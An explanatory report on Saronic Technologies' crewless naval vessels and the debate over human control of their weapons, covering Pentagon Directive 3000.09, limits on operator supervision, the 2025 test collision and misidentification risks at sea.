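# Saronic Technologies and the debate over autonomy and human control in naval weapons

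## What Saronic's vessels do on their own and what the company says about human control

Saronic Technologies is an American company that designs and builds autonomous surface vessels, which are boats and ships that navigate and carry out tasks without a crew aboard. The US Navy calls them unmanned surface vessels. The company started in September 2022 and is based in Austin, Texas. Its founders include chief executive Dino Mavrookas, a former Navy SEAL, and chief technology officer Vibhav Altekar, who had worked on robot submarines at the defence company Anduril. In April 2026 Saronic raised $1.75 billion at a valuation of $9.25 billion, according to the shipping news site gCaptain (2026).

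The company's main product is the Corsair, a 24-foot speedboat that can carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles and reach about 35 knots. In 2025 the Navy agreed to take Corsairs in batches until mid-2031, under a deal that DefenseScoop (2026) put at more than $392 million. By May 2026 Saronic had built its 300th vessel.

The Marauder is far larger, a 180-foot ship that can carry 150 metric tons of cargo or equipment and travel up to 5,400 nautical miles. Saronic won a Navy production contract for it in September 2026. Schuler (2026) noted in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* that Saronic disclosed neither the price nor the number of ships. On the same day, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* that the Navy planned to order 30 medium vessels, ten from each of three companies.

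The contract followed eight days of round-the-clock trials at sea. According to Saronic's account in Seapower's *Saronic Awarded Production Contract for Marauder Under U.S. Navy's MUSV Marketplace* (2026), the ship completed more than 140 test scenarios without failure. In some, it had to detect, track and follow other vessels using only passive sensors, which emit no radar signal that an opponent could use to find the ship.

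The Corsair drew wide attention on 8 June 2026, when one picked up the two-person crew of a US Army Apache helicopter that had gone down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, confirmed the rescue. The boat belonged to Task Force 59, the Navy's unit for crewless systems in the region, and arrived about two hours after the crash, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). It took the crew to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up.

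Mavrookas described the rescue in All-In's podcast interview *Saronic Founders* (5 August 2026) and called the Corsair "fully autonomous". But two experts interviewed for the BBC's *What we know about US sea drone used in helicopter crew rescue* thought a person had probably steered the boat by remote control. Both accounts can be true, because "autonomous" describes what the boat can do, and an operator may still steer it on a given mission.

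### The steps from navigation to the use of force

For any armed vessel of this kind, who supervises the boat is a separate question from who decides to use force. Both questions can arise in a single mission, for example if a Corsair is patrolling a busy strait and a small, fast craft turns towards it.

The boat must first navigate, which means holding a course, avoiding traffic and coping with waves. A person sets the task and may take over the helm, but software does most of the steering because a mission for even the smaller boats can last more than 30 days, as Altekar explained in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Q&A with Vib Altekar, Co-Founder and CTO of Saronic Technologies*. Saronic says its fleet has logged more than 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours of operation (Bahtic, 2026, *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps*), but a Navy test in 2025 ended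 in a collision that involved one of its boats.

Next the boat detects the approaching craft and tracks its position from moment to moment. The Marauder trials covered this ability.

Identifying a contact is harder because the same shape on a camera could be a fishing boat, a smuggler or a naval patrol. Software can label the contact, and a person may look at the video and confirm or reject the label.

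The next step is selection, which means choosing this particular craft, out of everything in view, as the one to attack. The last is engagement, in which the boat may launch a missile, fire a gun or, if it is packed with explosives, run into its target. A person may choose the target, approve the attack or call it off. Shadowing a ship requires much the same detection and tracking as attacking it, but an attack also requires selection and engagement. Saronic's account of the Marauder trials mentions neither of these two steps. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them by selection and engagement, so a boat does not become an autonomous weapon merely by steering itself for a month.

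### In the loop and on the loop

Writers describe the person's place in this sequence as in or on "the loop", which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains is a general name for a decision-making process. A system with a human **in the loop** waits for a person's approval before it takes a given action, while a system with a human **on the loop** acts unless a supervising person steps in.

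A boat that needs an operator's approval to fire and one that fires unless an operator objects look much the same when the operator isn't busy and the radio link is good. If the operator is busy or the link fails, only the second will fire.

Either phrase means little until someone specifies which action it refers to. Providence (2024) used the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, as an example. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar and calculates the best path to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but nobody is in the loop for the final chase.

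When more missiles are coming in than a warship's crew can handle, an operator can switch the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, to an automatic mode in which it uses an algorithm to target and hit them, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The operator approves the mode rather than each shot. Similarly, a claim that a Corsair has "a human in the loop" could mean that a person approves the launch of the mission, a change of course or the attack itself.

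### What Saronic has said about supervision

Most of the company's statements on human control concern how the boats are operated. On 30 July 2025 it unveiled Echelon, its software for planning and commanding missions. According to the release in Seapower (2025), a single operator can design a mission, test it in simulation, send it to several vessels and watch them carry it out from one interface. Saronic calls this "one-to-many operations". Echelon also shows live video and raises alerts based on the boats' sensors and mission data.

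In the same release Saronic wrote that real-time control is available "as needed", and that its vessels can also operate "without persistent communications". A navy will want both, but a vessel that is out of contact cannot be controlled in real time. Altekar told the Irregular Warfare Initiative that links at sea are poor partly because salt water on an antenna weakens the signal and much of the transmitted power is lost into the ocean. An enemy may also jam the link. *Saronic Technologies' Vibhav Altekar On Building 300 Autonomous Vessels In Two Years* (Forisha, 2026) summarises an interview in which Altekar discussed ships able to run for 30 to 40 days without human contact. During that time a supervisor ashore cannot intervene, so the only human control is through the instructions people gave the vessel before it sailed.

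*Advancing autonomy at sea*, a late 2025 Naval Today interview with Saronic, contains the company's most general statement on autonomy and human operators, which is that its autonomy "complements, rather than replaces, human operators". Saronic was talking about labour. It argued that autonomy lets a limited number of mariners do more work, and that the same logic applies in defence, where autonomy also keeps sailors further from danger. It did not say in that answer who approves an attack. Asked about foreign customers in the same interview, the company declined to discuss where its vessels are deployed "or how they are used".

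Saronic made a more specific claim when it launched the first Marauder in spring 2026, but the claim was published in two conflicting versions. In the press release printed in Naval News' *Saronic Launches First Marauder Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel*, Saronic promises operators "human-on-the-loop visibility" into the ship's internal autonomous operations. In Ocean News' *Saronic’s Marauder Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Enters On-Water Trials*, the same sentence has "human-in-the-loop". The first version is probably the original, because Naval News labels its text as Saronic's press release and the next paragraph in both versions describes operators intervening remotely in processes already under way, which is on-the-loop supervision.

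The choice of "on the loop" over "in the loop" has less bearing on weapons than it might seem. The sentence is about visibility, and the software reports the state of the vessel and its subsystems. An engineer ashore who can see that a pump is failing and shut it down is on the loop for the pump, but this doesn't show what control a person has over a missile.

In an undated McKinsey interview, *Dino Mavrookas on shipbuilding's autonomous future*, Mavrookas said he wants one person to be able to run a whole mission from a screen with little more than a mouse click and "a few pushes of a button". He wants the software to remove the "detailed cognitive load" and leave only the few pieces of information the person needs for "mission-critical decisions". In his account, a person still makes the important decisions, but software determines what information that person sees beforehand.

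The Pentagon puts less emphasis on the operator. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the office through which the Pentagon buys commercial technology, lists the Corsair in its catalogue. The problem statement in DIU's *Production Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary sUSV* calls for cheap autonomous craft that can together "detect, intercept, and deter noncooperative vessels with minimal human oversight". That phrase describes what the military needs. DIU used the phrase "minimal human intervention" for the Corsair itself and listed its missions as surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics. Interception need not involve shooting, since a boat can block or shadow another, but someone or something must first pick out the vessel to intercept, and DIU asked for little human oversight of the whole task.

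### Armed vessels and the decision to fire

On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs carrying explosives struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas Naval Base in Iran. CENTCOM announced the attack in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) and called it the first use of sea drones in combat by American forces. The boats were "one-way attack" drones, which destroy themselves on the target. Saronic confirmed its part the next day, writing that the boats were a "military variant" of the Corsair and that it was "proud that our technology supported this mission", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran*.

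The larger ship, the Marauder, may carry much heavier weapons. Mavrookas told All-In that it can hold the equivalent of 16 vertical launch tubes, which warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Forisha's list of topics for the Altekar interview includes a partnership to launch hypersonic weapons from crewless platforms. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, whose firm helped to launch Saronic, mentioned "the possibility of torpedoes" when he introduced an early interview with Mavrookas, *Navy SEAL & Saronic CEO Dino Mavrookas*. These statements concern what the vessels could carry, while the Bandar Abbas strike is the public demonstration of a Saronic vessel used as a weapon.

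Neither CENTCOM's announcement nor Saronic's statement explains who controlled the three boats, or whether anyone could have called them off in the last seconds. The target was a fixed installation, so planners could have chosen the point of impact before launch, and there is no sign that the boats searched for targets of their own. The Aviationist (2026) described footage from a camera on one of the Corsairs during its final approach to the pier. The boat must have sent this video over a data link before it blew up, but the footage does not show whether the boat could also receive commands or whether a person was steering.

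The Aviationist also cited a US defence official who told USNI News, a naval news service, that CENTCOM had conducted the operation directly, without Task Force 59. That identifies the headquarters responsible, but not how the boats navigated to the pier.

The founders have come close to addressing lethal decisions in conversation. When All-In asked what a navy loses without people aboard, Mavrookas said the "forward deployed decision makers" can be on crewed ships nearby while crewless ships enter combat areas. For a mission of long-range missile fire, he said, "you actually don't lose anything". Altekar took audience questions at the University of Austin in June 2025. The chapter list of the university's recording, *Saronic’s Vib Altekar on the Future of Maritime Warfare* (2026), includes "AI doesn't make decisions".

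These remarks are consistent with a fleet in which a person authorises every attack, but they do not commit Saronic to one. Mavrookas said where decision makers could sit but not which decisions they must make, and a chapter heading is too short to set out a detailed policy. Saronic's releases on Echelon and the Marauder, and its statement on the Iran strike, contain no rule on who may approve the use of force. A reasonable explanation is that the builder supplies the boats, while the armed forces that operate them set the rules for using weapons. This also limits how much the company can assure anyone about human operators, since the buyer may configure or command the boats differently.

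### How many boats can one person supervise?

The supervision that Saronic does describe has a practical limit, which is the operator's attention. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the company. Suppose one operator watches 20 boats, each boat raises 6 contacts an hour that need a human look, and each look takes 45 seconds. The demand on the operator is

20 × 6 × 45 = 5,400 seconds of attention in an hour of 3,600 seconds.

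The operator can review 80 of the 120 contacts. The other 40 carry over to the next hour, and the backlog keeps growing.

With the fleet cut to 13 boats, the reviews take a total of 3,510 seconds, which is just under an hour. But contacts may still have to wait, because they do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the operator reviews them in order, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of *s* × *ρ* / (2 × (1 − *ρ*)), where *s* is the time for one review and *ρ* is the share of the hour that reviews fill.

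| Boats | Contacts per hour for review | Attention needed (seconds) | Share of the hour | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 2,160 | 60% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 60 | 2,700 | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 13 | 78 | 3,510 | 97.5% | about 15 minutes |
| 20 | 120 | 5,400 | 150% | grows without limit |
| 20, with half the contacts filtered out | 60 | 2,700 | 75% | 68 seconds |

A Corsair at full speed covers almost nine nautical miles in 15 minutes, so an operator with 13 boats would be constantly busy and would still often look at a contact after the situation had changed. On these assumptions, one operator could manage eight boats. Marine Industry News reported an exercise in which eight Corsairs ran remotely controlled missions more than 70 nautical miles offshore, though a real exercise may have several operators.

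The effect of overload depends on whether the boats need approval for every attack. If they do, a long queue delays attacks, and a boat may be lost because permission came too late. When the queue is long, boats that are allowed to act unless someone objects will act on contacts no person has examined.

Saronic's reply is to filter what the operator sees. The company says that Echelon surfaces "only the most relevant data". As the last row of the table shows, if software correctly dismisses half the contacts as harmless, 20 boats place the same load on the operator as 10 would without filtering. Most traffic in a shipping lane is harmless, and a person who has to inspect every buoy and fishing boat will be tired when a real threat appears. A good filter could improve the operator's judgment by reserving it for the contacts that need it.

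It cannot remove automation bias, the tendency of supervisors to over-trust a machine that is usually right. Suppose the software labels 199 contacts out of 200 correctly. At 60 contacts an hour, the operator will see a wrong label about once every three hours and 20 minutes, after approving about 199 correct ones. Few people stay sceptical under those conditions. The approval is still recorded as a human decision, although the operator may have done little more than press a button. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues more broadly that growing autonomy can erode the integrity of the decision loop as AI systems move from analysing information to directing action.

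Operators may also be unable to see why the software reached its conclusion. DiNapoli describes military AI as inherently opaque algorithms in an inherently secretive environment. An operator who sees the word "hostile" beside a contact needs to know whether the label is based on the craft's speed, its shape or a radio signal, because each can mislead in a different way. Otherwise the operator can only accept the label or identify the contact again from the raw video, which takes far longer than 45 seconds.

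The filter makes errors too, and these are harder for a supervisor to catch. In the 20-boat example it dismisses 60 contacts an hour, or 1,440 a day. If it is wrong about one in 200, it hides about seven contacts a day that a person should have seen. Saronic's Marauder software keeps logs and can replay past data, so people could check a sample of the dismissed contacts afterwards and adjust the filter. That would improve later missions but would not help an operator who needed to see a contact at the time. In its Echelon release, Saronic gives no error rate for the alerts and no limit on the number of vessels one person may command.

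## How Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons applies to a crewless vessel

Any American force that arms a Saronic boat has to follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive is internal policy, so it binds the department but not its suppliers, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets conditions on their design, testing and approval, which are strictest when software rather than a person picks the target. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, said it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

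### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, even those that steer themselves, so it does not apply to an unarmed Corsair used only to monitor a strait. It also excludes mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

The directive sorts the weapons it covers by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track potential targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and guide the missile. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning their design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

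A specific target group is a discrete set of targets, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, not a type of ship. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this definition the most significant clarification in the new text, because the old text had left people unsure how much a weapon could do and still count as semi-autonomous (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

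Every weapon in these categories must be designed to let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

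This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop. The directive contains no such requirement, since it sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, quotes a Defense Department official who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

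Pentagon policy requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without such limits.

### Senior reviews, exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers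 have reviewed the weapon.

Fielding covers any operational use, including that of a prototype. If the Pentagon buys an autonomous weapon that a young company has already developed, it would still have to review the weapon before sending it on a real mission. Laboratory work and early experiments need no senior review.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
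- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review.

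The deputy secretary of defence can waive the requirement for senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, but Scharre points out that the 2023 wording lets any one of them request it. The waiver covers only the approval process, so the standard of human judgment and the testing rules still apply.

### One hull in five configurations

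Suppose the Navy uses the same hull in five ways.

| What the vessel does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only sensors | None, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms | No |
| Fires at a target that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Loses its link after the operator's choice | Semi-autonomous, if it attacks only that target | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
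| Defends itself against incoming drones under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under the exemption for defending crewless vessels |
| Hunts any vessel of a given class in an area | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

A refit can change how the policy classifies a vessel. Early armed drones began as unarmed surveillance aircraft, and critics complained that they had not been properly reviewed when they gained weapons. The 2023 directive requires senior review when a modification turns an existing system into an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

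BAE Systems, a British defence company, fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre Omani fast boat that was not built for autonomous operation. Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*, reported that during a test an operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack, and the system then aimed and fired a remote weapon station from about a kilometre away. The system could fire only at the designated target. According to BAE, a former Royal Marine working the same gun by hand had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results.

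The Pentagon's directive did not govern that trial, but the way BAE used the boat made it a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. The accuracy figures favour leaving the aiming to software, but they don't show whether software can tell a threat from a fishing boat. In a separate scenario without live fire, the same system identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it. If BAE combined the two scenarios and removed the operator's step, the boat would be an autonomous weapon.

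Losing the radio link does not by itself make a semi-autonomous vessel autonomous, because the operator has already selected the target. The directive treats "fire and forget" missiles the same way. The Corsairs that struck Bandar Abbas would also be semi-autonomous if planners chose the pier and software steered the boats to it.

A moving target is harder because its position becomes less certain with time. Ten minutes after the last contact, a craft capable of 30 knots could be anywhere within five nautical miles, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After 20 minutes the area is about 314 square nautical miles, and several similar craft may be inside it. A boat that can still identify the original target can attack it and remain semi-autonomous, but one that picks the most likely match has arguably selected the target itself. Without a link, the boat cannot get further input from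 the operator, so the directive's rule on time and place would require it to break off once it could no longer carry out the attack as intended.

An article in Just Security raises the same problem using the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, and the article calls for the Pentagon to settle such cases.

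The self-defence exemption for crewless vessels was new in 2023. Before then, senior officials had to approve an operator-supervised weapon for a crewless vessel even if the weapon was meant only to protect the vessel. Scharre noticed that the exemption for crewed ships covers only local defence against urgent or massed attacks, while the one for crewless vessels has no such limit.

The exemption clearly covers shooting down a drone that is diving at the boat, but it may cover other cases too. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a machine in enemy territory could count as defending it. He also observed that an enemy tank is equipment with people inside, and so is a speedboat. A crewless boat sent close to an enemy patrol could therefore end up fighting a crewed vessel under a rule that seems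 to be about protecting property. Supervision may also be limited, since nobody is aboard to switch the weapon off if the link fails.

A boat that searches for a class of vessel gets the most scrutiny, because a class is not a specific target group. Reviewers might still approve a two-hour search for one type of warship in a closed military area but refuse to allow the same software in a busy strait.

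A boat that normally waits for an operator's approval also needs senior review if it has a second mode in which it finds and attacks targets on its own. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether anyone intends the system to work autonomously. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself but which operators have used with a person making the final decision. The category of such a weapon may depend only on how it is set and what its operators are ordered to do. The directive requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

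### Testing software that changes every day

No matter how the Pentagon buys a weapon, its hardware and software must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Changes made after the first operational tests must also be checked to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive encourages automated tools such as simulation for these checks.

The amount of retesting depends on what changed. The directive calls the system's status its "operating state", which for a boat might be patrolling, tracking or engaging. The Pentagon's operational testing office can order extra tests for each new or revised state. A change to the rules for moving between states may require retesting the whole system. A patch that steadies the boat in rough water might need only a short check, but one that let it move from tracking to engaging without an operator would need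 far more testing.

Mavrookas told McKinsey that Saronic tries its autonomy in simulation, releases software updates daily, and tests each one in the ocean within 24 hours. "Within a week, we're getting that update to the government," he said.

This pace does not show a breach of the directive. Many Saronic boats may be unarmed, and delivering an update to the government does not necessarily mean installing it on an armed boat. The directive also supports fast reprogramming, because it requires reviewers to confirm, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time.

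To reconcile daily updates with the testing rules, the Navy could freeze the software on armed boats and accept new versions only after its own checks. Saronic could also keep navigation code separate from the code that identifies and engages targets, so that most updates need only automated tests. If one update in 50 changed the targeting code, about seven a year would need fuller trials. This would work only if the two were fully separate. The software that recognises a fishing boat to steer around it may also label contacts for a gun's operator, so a change made for navigation could alter what the operator sees. Mavrookas did not describe how the company or the Navy handles this.

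The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Criticism of the 2023 text

The campaign group Human Rights Watch welcomed the new geographic limits and the clearer rules for modified weapons, but judged the directive inadequate. The group objected that nobody has defined an appropriate level of human judgment or said who decides it. It also criticised the waiver and the lack of an outright ban, even on autonomous weapons that target people.

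Some of its objections concerned wording. The 2012 directive was meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the standard in the 2023 text is "sufficient confidence". The Pentagon also deleted several uses of the word "control". At a briefing in January 2023, an unnamed official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how "control" differed from "judgment", and that removing it kept the focus on the continuing requirement for human judgment.

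Human Rights Watch also argued that the new definition of "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but leaves out wider harm to civilians. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The text partly supports the official, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. Other paragraphs also limit the effect of deleting "control", because they still require protection against outsiders who interfere with a weapon.

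The criticism of secrecy is harder to answer. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When asked again in 2023, the spokesperson would not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever refused a weapon, or how much human judgment they consider appropriate for an armed boat.

### Does the definition reach the software ashore?

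Two articles from 2026 disagree about how far the definitions need to change. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the missile. They say the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many machines. They want the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or on a command network.

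An unarmed boat might detect a ship and send the data to software ashore, which selects the ship as a target and orders a second boat to fire. If reviewers consider each boat separately, the first is unarmed and the second only attacks the target it was given, even though no person selected that target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what the system does, so reviewers could already treat the whole network as one autonomous weapon, but the text doesn't clearly require them to.

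Just Security opposes an overhaul. It would keep the present categories, define a specific target group more narrowly and explain where AI agents that plan and carry out military tasks belong. This change would be easier to apply, but the CSIS proposal deals better with the two boats. The CSIS proposal's weakness is its breadth, because Bondar and Mande would include any agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That might include route planners and supply software, and a review that covers nearly everything is likely to become a formality. Bondar and Mande aren't asking for restraint either, since their article urges the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner.

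### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A revision could follow these instructions and still be stricter or looser than the present text. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A company such as Saronic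 could still write updates every day, but it could not send them to a boat in service without approval.

In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an adversary might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. The following week he told NOTUS he had heard nothing. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried about the revision because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

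The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then drafted such a law in its version of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, the Arms Control Association reported. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control of it. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a principle that Senator Mark Kelly promoted, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

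For a crewless boat, the rules on supervision and manual control would matter most, because they are difficult to meet without a radio link. The draft still leaves "appropriate" judgment open to interpretation, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill had not become law by 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to both armed services committees, and the fate of the autonomy rules was still unsettled.

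Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress would have to authorise the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

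The new command is to have "service-like authorities", which could complicate the directive's division of labour. The military services develop weapons, test them and submit them for review, while combatant commanders must use them as approved. Special Operations Command already does both jobs. But if the new command also develops the boats it sends to sea, the same headquarters could be judging whether a weapon needs senior review while pushing to field it quickly.

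## How accidents and unintended escalation could happen at sea

Pentagon reviewers try to find a weapon's faults before it goes to sea. The Navy's trials suggest some of the faults to expect, and one of the best-documented failures involved a Saronic boat.

### The 2025 collision off California

In July 2025 the Navy tested drone boats from Saronic and its rival BlackSea Technologies off the California coast. One boat stalled, and while officials worked on a software problem, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and the other was BlackSea's GARC, a high-speed boat with the same 1,000-pound payload (*New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025). The companies had not confirmed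 this.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had together caused the accident. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and external software meant to control them. The person gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, when a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. In that case, someone had mistakenly sent a command that started the engine, The Maritime Executive reported.

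This account relies on one anonymous source and doesn't establish whether Saronic's own software made the Corsair stall. It also doesn't explain why the moving boat failed to avoid a stationary one, a basic task for any vessel that steers itself.

The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a defence company whose software controlled some of the vessels. L3Harris defended the product's safety.

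The collision was a navigation failure and did not involve choosing or attacking targets. It still matters for armed boats because an order to call off an attack may have to pass from outside software to a boat's own systems, the kind of connection that reportedly broke down.

Later results are better, but the clean run of trials that Saronic reported for the Marauder does not rule out faults. A ship that failed 2% of the time would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of passing 140 independent scenarios in a row. Thirty such ships, each doing ten comparable tasks a day, would average six failures a day.

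Corsairs have also served in the Middle East since March 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). Their best-known success there was rescuing the Apache crew, but military officials said an operator was piloting the boat remotely (AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*), so the rescue is little evidence of how well Corsairs navigate autonomously.

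### When many boats share one fault

Suppose the Navy sends out 50 boats, and each has a 1% chance of failing during the mission. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 whether the boats fail separately or together, but the spread of outcomes is very different in the two cases.

| Outcome | Boats fail independently | All boats share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| No boat fails | 60.5% | 99% |
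| One boat fails | 30.6% | 0% |
| Two to four fail | 8.9% | 0% |
| Five or more fail | about 0.015% | 1%, and all 50 fail |

If faults occur independently in each boat, a commander can send a few spares and expect to finish the mission, but spares don't help against a fault that all the boats share.

A real fleet falls somewhere between the two columns. Engines and antennas mostly break one at a time, but every boat with the same software version has the same bugs. Frequent updates can fix bugs or spread new ones quickly. The Navy could update a few boats first and leave the rest on the older version for a week, though the rest would go without the latest fixes. It could also buy from several companies, as it plans to do with its medium vessels. That reduces the chance of one bug disabling the whole fleet, but it creates more connections between companies' products, and those connections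 can fail, as they did off California.

A shared fault would also be harder for an opponent to recognise as a fault. A foreign captain who sees one boat swerve towards his ship may suspect a malfunction. If 50 boats swerve at the same moment, he will probably think someone has ordered an attack.

### Misidentification in crowded water

Suppose a strait contains 1,000 civilian vessels and 10 hostile ones, and software that classifies vessels is right 99% of the time about each kind. It would wrongly flag about 10 civilian vessels as hostile and correctly flag about 10 hostile ones, so about half the vessels it flags would be civilian.

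The result depends heavily on how rare hostile vessels are.

| Civilian vessels | Hostile vessels | Accuracy | Civilians flagged | Hostiles flagged | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 99% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99% | 10 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 1 | 9.99 | 9% |

If a navy tested this classifier on equal numbers of civilian and hostile vessels, 99% of the vessels it flagged would be hostile. On a quiet day in a shipping lane, where almost every vessel is civilian, that share would be far lower.

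A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Two independent checks at 99% would leave, on average, 0.1 civilian vessels flagged and 9.8 hostile ones. But a second boat running the same software may well misidentify the same fishing boat in the same glare. A human operator is a more independent check, provided there is time to look.

People also make serious targeting mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz, mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the same strait after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, the military said in Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The military has not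 blamed an autonomous vessel for it. The fair comparison is therefore between the error rates of software and those of tired, frightened crews. Software could turn out to be safer by that measure, but it carries a particular danger because it can repeat one error across a whole fleet.

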